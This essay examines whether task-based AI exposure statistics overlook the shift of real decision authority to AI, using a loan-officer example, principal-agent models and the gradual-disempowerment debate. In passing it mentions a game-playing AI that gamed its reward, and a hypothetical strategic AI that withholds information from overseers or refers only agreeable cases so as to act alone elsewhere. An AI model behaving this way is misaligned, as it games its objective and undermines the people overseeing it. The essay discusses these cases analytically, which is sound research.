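# Do task-share measures of automation miss the transfer of decisions to AI?

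## How task shares are counted and what decision authority means

Task-share measures of automation estimate AI's reach into work as a percentage of tasks. Researchers break an occupation into tasks, judge whether AI could do or already does each one, and add up the answers, usually giving more weight to tasks that take more time. With employment figures, they can extend the estimate from occupations to an industry or a country. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on task-based figures to describe which workers AI may affect.

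Decision authority, unlike task share, concerns who settles a question, such as whether a bank makes a loan, which supplier a firm picks, or when a piece of work counts as finished. A junior employee can do most of the work on a case that a senior partner then decides in ten minutes. AI systems now make recommendations as well as draft and calculate, so they could gain a good deal of authority without taking over many hours of work. A statistic built from tasks might not show this change.

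### From a task list to a percentage

Most of these figures start from O\*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and lists 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Each task is a short sentence, such as "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" for computer systems engineers.

Take a loan officer, with the list cut down to five tasks and with invented hours and ratings.

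| Task | Share of working time | Rating | Score | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | 40% | E2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Checking figures | 25% | E2 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Writing up the file | 20% | E1 | 1 | 20 |
| Judging the application | 10% | E2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Telling the applicant | 5% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 57.5 |

The ratings come from a scale in Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The rater asks whether access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would at least halve the time a person needs for the task without loss of quality. E0 means no. E1 means yes, with the model alone. E2 means yes, but only with further software built around the model, and E3 means that the model would also have to handle images. The usual conversion gives E1 a score of 1, E2 and E3 a score of 0.5, and E0 nothing. The occupation's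 figure is then the weighted sum

exposure = Σ (time shareᵢ × scoreᵢ),

which for the loan officer comes to 57.5%. That does not mean AI will do 57.5% of the job. Exposure is a rating of how far AI could perform or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it so.

The time shares in the table are partly guesswork too. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations, but not the hours spent on them. Eloundou and colleagues instead weighted tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplemental. Mouchel and colleagues use shares that researchers derived from workers' answers about frequency, and a team at the AI company Anthropic had its own model estimate the time.

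### Ratings of what AI could do

Eloundou and colleagues had human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 apply their scale to the O\*NET list. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks done by about 19%. Workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster at the same quality with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top of it. The ratings describe the AI of early 2023 and are now out of date, though economists were still using them in employment studies in 2026. Eloundou and colleagues offered exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", so the measure was not meant to show whether AI helps or replaces the worker, or which of them makes the final decision.

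Most of the software behind the gap between 15% and roughly half had yet to be built. Scoring tasks that need such software (E2 tasks) at 0.5 is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right score. The loan officer's exposure is 20%, all of it from the write-up, if E2 tasks get no credit, and 95% if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues count workers as exposed when their occupation scores above 0.5, so every loan officer in the country would be exposed at half credit and none would be at quarter credit (38.75%). Across the whole economy, the 2023 ratings give 5.5 million exposed US workers with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

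They also rated every task afresh, using seven open-weight models. When they gave those models news and research passages, workplace descriptions and a fixed reasoning procedure, the number of exposed workers fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, although the AI being assessed had not changed. When they also adjusted the ratings to match observed use, the exposure score for court reporters fell from 0.96 on the 2023 ratings to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Results vary so much between reasonable methods that a shift of a few percentage points of a job's time would be hard to detect even if it were in the data.

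In the reasoning procedure, each model splits a task into two to five subtasks and labels the whole task by its bottleneck, the subtask that takes the most time. This is sensible for estimating saved hours because it stops a trivial step from making a whole task look exposed. But it also means that a two-minute decision after an hour of reading cannot determine the task's label.

### Records of what people do with AI

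Ratings of what AI could do far exceed its actual use. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of "observed exposure" meant to reflect actual use more closely. They match anonymised Claude traffic to O\*NET tasks. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and the 2023 ratings marked it as feasible. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentative use, in which a person works with the AI, gets half weight. The figure for an occupation is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

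Observed exposure was far lower than the 2023 scale's ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, it was 33%, compared with a rating of 94%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers had none. Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and found that users' estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do alone were systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

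The 2023 ratings treat "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed, yet Anthropic reports that people had not used Claude for it often enough to show up in the usage data. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal limits and human checks among the possible explanations for such gaps. But authorising a refill means exercising a right that most staff do not have, and the scale rates the task only for speed, just as it would rate typing a letter.

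The half weight for augmentation relies on a classification from the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. The classification sorts conversations into five patterns. Automation covers directive use, where the person hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, where the person keeps giving further instructions. Augmentation covers task iteration, where the person develops something together with Claude; validation, where the person has Claude check existing work; and learning, where the person asks Claude to explain something.

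In September 2025, Anthropic reported that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total and that automation made up about half of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. Automation accounted for 77% of uses among businesses that connect their own software to the model. In data from November 2025, augmentation was slightly ahead on Claude.ai, at about 52% against 45% for automation (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly again on Claude.ai, and automation had fallen in the business traffic (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's newest report, from June 2026, defines the split and uses it to compare users but gives no new overall figure.

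These percentages are weak evidence about control, because they depend on who is using the product. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* (Urwin, 2026) reports that directive use made up 29.4% of conversations among longer-standing users and 38.1% among newer ones in the February data. An influx of new users could therefore raise the automation share even if no individual changed their behavior. The labels also don't reliably show who makes the decisions. When a user sends an email back three times until the tone is right, the exchange counts as automation, although the user is firmly in charge. Someone who asks Claude to explain which of two pension plans is better, and then signs up for the one it recommends, would probably be counted under learning, which is a form of augmentation.

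A newer scale in Anthropic's June report comes closer to measuring decision authority. It rates how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Sessions in Claude Code, a tool that began with programming and can carry out long pieces of work, score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference arises because people delegate more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt, but a list of tasks would count each as one blog post.

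### Who settles a question

People have long observed that automation moves control as well as labour. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) begins by describing the history of industrial automation as a reallocation of tasks, discretion and control. It then classifies 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies by whether current technology could take over a non-trivial share of the labour. The exposed share of tasks runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, so American ratings should not be assumed to hold in other countries. The classification does not cover discretion or control. This is probably due more to the source data than to an oversight, since O\*NET lists what workers do but not who may overrule whom.

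In the study of organisations, a decision right is the recognised right to settle a given question. A bank might give its loan officers the right to approve loans of up to $50,000 and reserve anything larger for a manager. Discretion is the range of choices a person may make without asking anyone. An officer who can set the interest rate has more discretion than one who can only accept or reject a rate set by head office.

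Formal authority is the right on paper to make a decision, including the right to overrule. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and it depends on who has the information. For example, a car owner has formal authority over repairs because none can go ahead without the owner's consent. But if a mechanic reports that the brakes need replacing, and the owner agrees without being able to assess them, the mechanic has real authority over that decision. Economists have modelled how the two kinds of authority can be held by different parties. Real authority can shift without any change to the documents. An owner who learned to inspect brakes, for instance, would regain it.

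Agreement alone is weak evidence of whether someone is deferring. An expert owner may also approve every repair, because the mechanic is right every time. The two owners differ in what they would have done about a bad recommendation. With AI in the mechanic's place, a person defers when they adopt the AI's answer because the AI gave it and would otherwise have chosen differently. A person who checks the answer and finds it correct is not deferring, though the record of approvals looks the same.

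### The loan officer's verdict

Suppose the bank, which has used no AI until now, installs a system that recommends a verdict on every application, and the officer approves the recommendations. A loan still needs the officer's formal approval (sign-off) to be valid, and the officer may reject or change any recommendation (an override). The rest of the job stays the same.

Only one of the five tasks has changed, and it takes up 10% of the officer's time, so a time-weighted task count can record at most 10%. Under the Anthropic measure's weights, the figure is 10% if the analyst codes the use as automated and 5% if the analyst codes it as augmentation, which is a natural reading when a person signs every decision. With the augmentation coding, a statistic restricted to automated tasks would show zero. Observed exposure would also be zero if the bank's system ran on another company's model,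 because the measure draws only on Claude traffic, or if the 2023 ratings had marked judging applications as infeasible. Rated exposure stays at 57.5 points, because judging contributes 5 points both before and after the bank buys the system.

Every loan that the bank makes or refuses passes through that 10% of the officer's time.

Two branches might use the same system differently. At one, the officer reads each file and forms a view before opening the system's recommendation. At the other, the officer opens the recommendation and clicks "approve". The task list and sign-off are identical, and the coding may well be too, even though real authority has largely passed to the system at the second branch and barely shifted at the first.

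The second branch may even end up looking less automated. Judging applications used to take four hours of a 40-hour week, and the officer who clicks needs perhaps one. If the saved hours stay empty and somebody re-estimates the time shares, judging falls from 10% of the job to one hour in 37, or under 3%. That share is also the most a count can record for it. The task's weight therefore shrinks just when the person stops deliberating over it. In practice analysts reuse the same weights for years, so the effect might take a while to appear.

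Weighting tasks by importance instead of time would help a little. If officers rated their five tasks 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 on a five-point scale, judging would account for 5 of the 19 points, or about 26%. But the two branches would still receive the same figure.

The mismatch can also run the other way. A system that collected the documents, checked the figures and wrote up the file would take over 85% of the officer's hours, yet the officer could still decide every loan. The system might influence those decisions, though, because it would also select what the officer sees.

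A made-up bank can show that task shares and decision authority may diverge, but not that they do so on a scale that matters. The question is whether task-share measures miss a transfer of decisions to AI that is large enough, and separate enough from the movement of tasks, to need its own measure. One view is that they do, because AI can acquire real authority while the task count stays the same, as at the second branch. Defenders of the existing statistics reply that deciding is itself work that people do, so if authority generally follows the work, a good count of tasks will pick up the transfer. A third view is that both sides are wrong to split a job into separate tasks. On this view, a job is a task bundle, a set of tasks that one person combines, and if the value of each task depends on how the others go, adding "decides" to the list would repeat the mistake of treating tasks as separate.

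## The case that authority can move while task counts stand still

The claim that authority can move to AI unnoticed needs an explanation of why a firm would let this happen while its rules, job descriptions and task lists stay the same. A bank that has the right to decide every loan, for example, has no obvious reason to let a machine decide most of them. Economists developed an explanation in the 1990s for human subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who can overrule a subordinate at any time but often prefers not to, because the subordinate knows more. One ordinary example is top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

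### The model

A principal (the boss) and an adviser face several possible projects and can carry out one or none. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would do so much damage that someone who can't tell them apart does better to choose none than to pick at random. For a bank, the projects could be the loan amounts, rates and terms it might offer an applicant, and choosing none means refusing the loan.

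Both parties investigate. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser succeeds with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which yields a benefit B. If only the adviser is informed, he recommends his own favourite. That is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1, and she approves it because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens and nobody gains. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

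EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what the checking costs her. The adviser's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e, and that is his real authority. His formal authority is zero throughout.

Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence of the two parties' interests. In the simplest version of their model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. If α is 0.8, the adviser's pick is also the principal's best option 80% of the time and gives her no benefit the other 20%.

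The principal still has to choose how hard to check. A slightly higher E gains her the difference between B and the αeB she can expect by relying on the adviser. She adds effort until that gain equals the extra cost:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

So she checks less when the adviser is better informed or has interests closer to hers. This is her best choice, given the effort checking takes.

### AI as the adviser

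Now suppose AI is the adviser and the loan officer is the principal, acting in the bank's interest. If B = 1, α = 0.8 and the cost of checking is E²/2, the officer's rule becomes E = 1 − 0.8e. The bank already uses a system that finds the best terms half the time, and the vendor replaces it with one that finds them 95% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the model.

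| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer is informed and decides (E) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| AI's choice stands ((1 − E)e) | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Neither is informed, loan refused | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Cost of checking (E²/2) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Bank's payoff | 0.58 | 0.79 |

AI's real authority rises from a fifth of the decisions to nearly three quarters. Only about a third of that rise comes directly from the better system. If the officer had kept checking at the old rate of 0.60, the AI's choice would have stood in 38% of cases. The rest of the rise comes from her decision to check less. With these cost figures, AI's real authority equals αe², so it grows with the square of the system's success rate.

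The bank benefits from letting this happen. It loses more from the AI's picks than before (0.14 in all, up from 0.04), because they now settle far more cases and a fifth of their potential value is still lost. But it loses much less to needless refusals and spends much less on checking. If the officer kept checking at her old rate, the payoff would be 0.72 instead of 0.79.

Neither the task list nor the bank's rules have changed, so a count of adopted uses would be the same in both columns. A fresh exposure rating might go up, but only for the 10% of the officer's hours spent judging. The approval rate would also change little. If α is the chance of a shared favourite, the officer approves 88% of recommendations before the upgrade and about 95% after it. A manager who saw that rise would probably conclude that the new system was slightly better and that little else had changed.

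In the model, AI that serves the bank's interests more closely ends up making more of the decisions, because the officer has even less reason to look. At e = 0.95, raising α from 0.8 to 1 lifts AI's real authority from 0.72 to 0.90. The bank's payoff also rises, to 0.95, so whether a transfer of authority is harmful is a separate question from whether it has taken place.

### Workload and timing

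In the model, authority can also move to the AI when the AI doesn't improve. Aghion and Tirole let one superior oversee several subordinates, with the burden of checking depending on her total effort. With the same figures and a system that succeeds half the time, an officer responsible for one stream of applications checks it with probability 0.60. If she is responsible for three, she checks each with probability 0.20, and the AI's real authority doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. A bank could cause this by not replacing two officers who retire. Urgency also gives the AI more authority, because the superior investigates less thoroughly when a decision can't wait.

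The AI's real authority also depends on when the officer investigates. The table assumes that she investigates at the same time as the AI, as at the branch where she reads each file before opening the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who waits for a proposal and investigates only if one arrives. If she cannot verify the adviser's claims, her rate of checking then depends only on α, so it is 0.20 here however good the system is. The AI's real authority is then 0.40 with the weaker system and 0.76 with the stronger one.

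This habit of waiting lowers the bank's payoff, but by much less as the AI improves. With the weaker system, the payoff is 0.41 when the officer waits and 0.58 when she forms her own view. With the stronger system, the figures are 0.78 and 0.79. A rule that officers must read the file first would therefore be easy to defend with the weaker system and hard to defend with the stronger one, at least on grounds of profit.

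### Where AI differs from a human adviser

The human adviser in the model gets a private benefit b when his favourite project goes ahead, perhaps an easier job or a better career. An AI may have no such benefit, and without some other divergence of interests α would be 1. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe another source of divergence. Developers train many AI systems to score well on a stated reward, which almost never captures everything people want, just as a contract almost never covers every contingency. The paper cites a system that OpenAI rewarded with points in a boat-racing game. The system circled the point-scoring targets and never finished the race. Similarly, a lending system rewarded for avoiding defaults might turn down good customers whom the bank would like to keep.

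The officer's rule for checking contains α and e but not b, so it is the same whether the adviser's picks diverge from hers because of ambition or because of a badly specified reward.

The adviser's side carries over less well. Aghion and Tirole's human adviser chooses how hard to work, according to

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where g here is the cost of his own effort. The more the boss checks, the less often his favourite survives and the less he bothers to find out. With people, then, the two effects feed each other: less checking produces more initiative, and more initiative gives the boss less reason to check. The worked example leaves this out and treats e as given, which suits AI. A vendor sets the system's success rate, and the system doesn't slacken because an officer reads the file.

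In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm always does best to overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to overrule them often. That reason doesn't apply to AI, so a firm that stretches its staff across too many AI systems loses control without getting the extra initiative that made overload worthwhile with people. The firm still saves on wages, which may be enough reason to do it.

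Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the adviser's side to AI only for systems that could act strategically to protect their goals, and they call this part more speculative. Such a system would have to weigh how much its overseers know as well as how often they intervene, and it might have reason to withhold the information they would need to overrule it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues on different grounds that the usual ways of controlling an agent (pay, monitoring and penalties) may do little to govern AI agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

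I would put more weight on a further gap, though it concerns the officer more than the AI.

In the model, an officer who checks successfully learns the worth of every option independently of the adviser. In practice she may be reading a summary that the AI wrote, in which case her hours of checking overstate E. AI could also make real checking easier, for instance by finding the contradictory pay slip on page 40. If it halved the burden of checking at e = 0.95, she would check with probability 0.48 and AI's real authority would fall from 0.72 to 0.49. The direction of the effect depends on whether the tools help her test the recommendation or only help her understand it.

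### Authority on loan

Aghion and Tirole assume that a firm can permanently transfer a decision right by contract. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that it cannot do so internally, because a boss who delegates a decision can later overturn it, and courts won't stop her. Formal authority therefore stays at the top. Delegated authority is informal and revocable, and rests on the boss's promise to let subordinates' decisions stand. If she keeps that promise, it is because breaking it would lose her their trust and future effort.

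A bank can repeatedly overrule its AI lending system without demoralising it, so taking a decision back does less harm than it would with a human manager. The bank also isn't bound by any promise to let the system's decisions stand. If they do stand, it is because nobody knows enough to reject them or because finding out would take too much effort. Whether a firm can then recover the authority in practice depends on whether anyone there still has the knowledge. Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *AI v.s. Humans as Managers*, have begun to study the related choice between a human and an AI supervisor for a worker whose job is harder on some days than others. Their human manager can adapt to the worker's situation, while their AI manager acts only on public information.

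A firm may also deliberately withhold authority from AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a principal who can let either an employee or an AI decide. The AI's choice is closer than the employee's to what the principal wants, but the employee will put effort into learning about the options only if that effort is likely to affect the decision. A loan officer who knows that the AI's decision will stand has little reason to study the file. When the principal wants the employee to make that effort, she becomes more likely to leave the decision with the employee, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. As *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) summarises the result, firms may resist delegating to AI even when it performs better.

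This effect works against a transfer of authority, so better AI doesn't automatically bring one. Its strength depends on how much the person's knowledge still adds. In the worked example, the officer's checking adds 0.18 to the bank's payoff when the AI succeeds half the time, but only 0.03 when it succeeds 95% of the time. The motive that Athey and colleagues describe would probably weaken in much the same way, except in work where the AI's failures are rare but very expensive, or where junior staff have to develop into experts.

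Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe a pressure in the other direction. AI can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it lets whoever is in charge process far more information. Both change where a firm should place control. For example, a branch officer who knows the town's builders has real authority because head office doesn't know them, but head office has less need to ask the officer once a model holds that knowledge.

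### Three routes past the task count

A firm can replace staff with AI without settling who decides. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models when organisations make this replacement and warns against reading the model as a theory of authority transfer. It notes that what happens to authority depends on who can evaluate outputs, recognise exceptions and bear responsibility. Real authority can pass to AI by at least three routes that a count of tasks would miss or record as something else.

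#### AI sets the options

Tony Bader, a technology executive, gives the examples of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). Each still makes the final choice. Suppose ten suppliers could do a job and the system shows the director only three. If its selection were unrelated to her preferences, her favourite would be missing from the list in seven purchases out of ten, and she would never know. A task count would record only the hour saved on compiling the list.

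*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on the use of AI in management decisions, concludes directly from Aghion and Tirole that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers still sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) extends the point to research, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence are presented can shape a decision without the right to approve it.

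A contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber, in *A modest proposal for the use of AI* (2026), recalls from experience that people at the top of large organisations receive documents in which others have already laid out the options. This practice predates AI, which weakens any claim that AI is taking the power to set the options from bosses, who often didn't have it. The staff who used to write those documents lose it instead. Their colleagues might object and their boss could ask what they had left out, so a firm that replaces several of them with one system has fewer chances to catch an omitted option.

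#### Approval becomes nominal

The officer who approves whatever she cannot assess is the case Aghion and Tirole originally described, and regulators have begun to recognise it. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes a September 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights: "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need permission and enough time to act on that view.

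The organisation scholar Nicolai Foss makes a similar argument in a November 2026 essay on whether the human in the loop is an illusion. According to Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Foss starts from a trial in which analysts mostly chose the options their AI agent favoured, and he uses Aghion and Tirole to explain why that matters. He grants that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. He says oversight requires expertise, independent judgement and effective authority, which includes time and freedom from pressure to approve.

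These conditions fit the model closely. Expertise and time make checking easier, but the reviewer must be independent for checking to yield any knowledge that didn't come from the adviser. Foss writes that a reviewer who adopts the AI's assumptions at the outset "may provide little independent scrutiny, even if the subsequent review is conscientious." Adding approvers doesn't help much either. If three departments back the same investment after consulting the same system, their approvals may all rest on a single assessment.

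#### AI decides which cases reach a person

Many firms let AI settle routine cases and refer the difficult ones to staff. Suppose a bank's system settles 900 of every 1,000 applications and refers 100 to an officer, who studies them carefully and reverses the system's provisional verdict on 20. If the bank drew those 100 at random, it could infer that she would have reversed about 180 of the other 900. If the system chose them, the bank could infer almost nothing about the rest. A task count would show that AI now handles most applications, but the figure would be the same however the 100 were chosen.

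Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered whether an AI's willingness to ask for human input could be evidence of its alignment. They saw that the frequency of its requests would not be enough, because a strategic system could ask about matters on which it and its overseers already agree and act alone where they differ. A milder version of the problem can arise without any strategy, since a system that refers only the cases in which its confidence is low never asks anyone to review its confident mistakes.

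### What happens when institutions need people less

So far the bank has lost nothing by the transfer. Its payoff is higher, and on paper it can take its decisions back. But the payoff doesn't include the interests of applicants or the public. Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) extend the argument from a single firm to society, calling it "gradual disempowerment". Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of people's ability to influence outcomes that matter to them.

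They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can withhold something an institution needs have leverage over it, even without a formal vote. AI then replaces their contributions one at a time, and each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, as the upgrade did for the bank. But each one also makes the institution less dependent on people, which reduces the pressure on it to take account of them. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour, for example, has less reason to represent them.

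Kulveit and co-authors describe people losing influence to AI in three domains, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios. In the economy, people lose both their jobs and their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated content changes which ideas spread. In politics, an effective bureaucracy run by AI leaves no mechanism for democratic participation. The process does not require any AI system to seize power, but it ends with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in a line from Kulveit and co-authors quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

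Competition drives much of this transfer of authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, argues that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If people in those teams let the AI's values shape the output, and the teams still beat unaided rivals on cost or quality, then important work drifts away from what people value even though humans remain involved in all of it. The bank example has the same structure. If an officer keeps checking at the old rate, her bank's payoff is about 8% lower than a rival's.

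The long-run argument only partly supports the claim that authority moves while task counts stand still. One of its main mechanisms is the replacement of labour, which a task count tracks reasonably well, but the count would miss when authority moves. If AI does 95% of the work at a port and the remaining 5% is indispensable, the dockers can still close the port by walking out, so they keep nearly all their leverage. When AI takes over the last 5%, the task share rises by five points and that leverage disappears. In other institutions, leverage might disappear much earlier, if officials come to rely on AI for advice while hardly any jobs have changed.

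### The objection that someone stays in charge

The main objection is that the argument fails unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its owners want. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough notes, applies this objection to the economy, culture and the state. If human labour loses its value, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. People with money also decide which culture finds buyers. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI advisers are truthful, they will be warned that they are about to lose power and will have every reason to coordinate to prevent it.

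Davidson still sees a serious danger that power ends up with a small number of people. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also objects to treating every handover of decisions as a loss, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might decide better on their behalf. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also allows for this possibility. In its framework, humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. A loan applicant, for example, may well prefer a fair machine to a prejudiced officer.

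Defenders of the argument reply that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. A ministry's system might serve the ministry and its goals rather than the minister. It could then obey the institution perfectly while the minister signs papers she has no means of judging, as the bank officer does. If the systems served the head of government personally, the result would be a dictatorship, and others would fight it. Formal power is also a poor guarantee of real power over long periods. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it.

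The royal example supports the defenders less than it seems to. English kings lost their power through open conflict, not through a series of unnoticed conveniences. Parliament fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The history shows that a person can keep an office after losing its power, but it is weak evidence that this happens quietly. The point about the minister is stronger because it needs only the mechanism that Aghion and Tirole described. Davidson would answer that the minister can ask a truthful AI whether she is losing control. That works if she has such an adviser and wants to know, and if rival governments do not punish her for slowing down.

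Some critics rely on law instead. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the objection that institutions will protect people even when AI no longer needs them. Institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that the strong one would lose a lot in a conflict, but this works only while that loss is large compared with what the AI can produce. A law that still binds after people have lost their leverage needs an enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much it cares about them, and if the constraint is within the AI itself, it is a form of alignment. The legal answer therefore depends on Davidson's condition that the AI be aligned.

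*Why do we need social singularity?* disputes a different premise, that AI will keep improving without interruption. This objection matters more for how far the transfer of decisions goes than for how it begins, because in the worked example a single upgrade was enough to move half of the bank's decisions.

Davidson's last argument is that a sudden takeover might leave no chance to respond, whereas gradual disempowerment would let people study the problem as it develops and use AI to help fix it. This is a good reason to think gradual disempowerment is more manageable, provided that somebody can observe it as it happens. Kulveit and co-authors propose estimating human disempowerment for this purpose.

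## The case that task counts are enough

Someone who relies on task data could accept that authority can gradually shift to AI and still see no need for a new statistic. They could argue that an accurate, current count of tasks gives governments and firms most of the information they need, because any important transfer of decisions will eventually show up as work that AI does and people no longer do. Hardly anyone defends this view at length. Researchers mostly assume it when they take the task as their unit, note what it leaves out and proceed. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, for example, leaves decision rights outside its model in this way. Still, the assumption has better support than these researchers usually give it.

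### A guide to labour demand

Task measures come out of research on wages and employment, so it seems fair to judge them on that. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo supplied the standard model in 2018 and 2019. It lines up all the tasks in an economy, from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do. Machines perform every task up to a threshold I, and people perform the rest, up to N. In the simplest version, where each task takes an equal share of spending, people's share of income equals their share of tasks, N − I, and the wage is

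w = (N − I) × Y/L,

where Y is output and L is the number of workers. Automation raises I. That lowers the share of income going to workers (the displacement effect), but it also makes production cheaper and raises output per worker (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise N and restore some of the lost share.

Suppose people do 60% of tasks and AI reduces that share to 54%. Wages then fall unless output per worker rises by more than 11%. If new tasks bring the share back up to 57%, a rise of a little over 5% is enough to keep wages from falling.

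Economists built task counts to measure demand for labour, not to track who decides a loan application. A loan officer who now approves AI recommendations without assessing them, but works the same hours for the same pay, is still supplying the labour that the bank demands. A task count that does not change in her case is therefore correct.

The evidence on whether exposure predicts employment is mixed. The strongest evidence that it does comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and sorted their occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure ratings. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore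 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

The gap shrinks by about half when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how many people in each occupation have degrees. They call their findings descriptive and note that education could be an alternative explanation or the way AI has its effect.

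Exposure ratings may partly pick out jobs in which young people do badly whenever hiring slows. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to compare young workers in exposed industries with those in other industries, and then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had lost about 16% on this measure. But Meng and Chen found similar losses, of about 15% and 18%, when they applied the same exposure classification to the recessions of 2001 and 2008 and their aftermaths, when no firm had a language model.

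The one difference between the episodes is that employment in exposed industries shrank for both age groups in the earlier ones, but this time it fell for the young and roughly held up for older workers. We would expect this pattern if firms were handing junior work to AI, but a hiring freeze would also produce it. A second public source, a monthly household survey, gives a recent loss of about 12%, but the estimate drops to about 2% when every combination of occupation, state and month is weighted equally.

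Other results are mixed. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Meng and Chen report that Danish research comparing workplaces by their actual adoption of AI found no early-career decline specific to adopters. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding those who wanted a job but were not searching.

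Exposure scores do worst as forecasts of unemployment. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison of a decade of these scores. The comparison found that the scores correlate weakly with one another, sometimes negatively, and that no single score predicts unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five scores explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. So the scores are passable for identifying where hiring of young people has weakened, but poor for much else.

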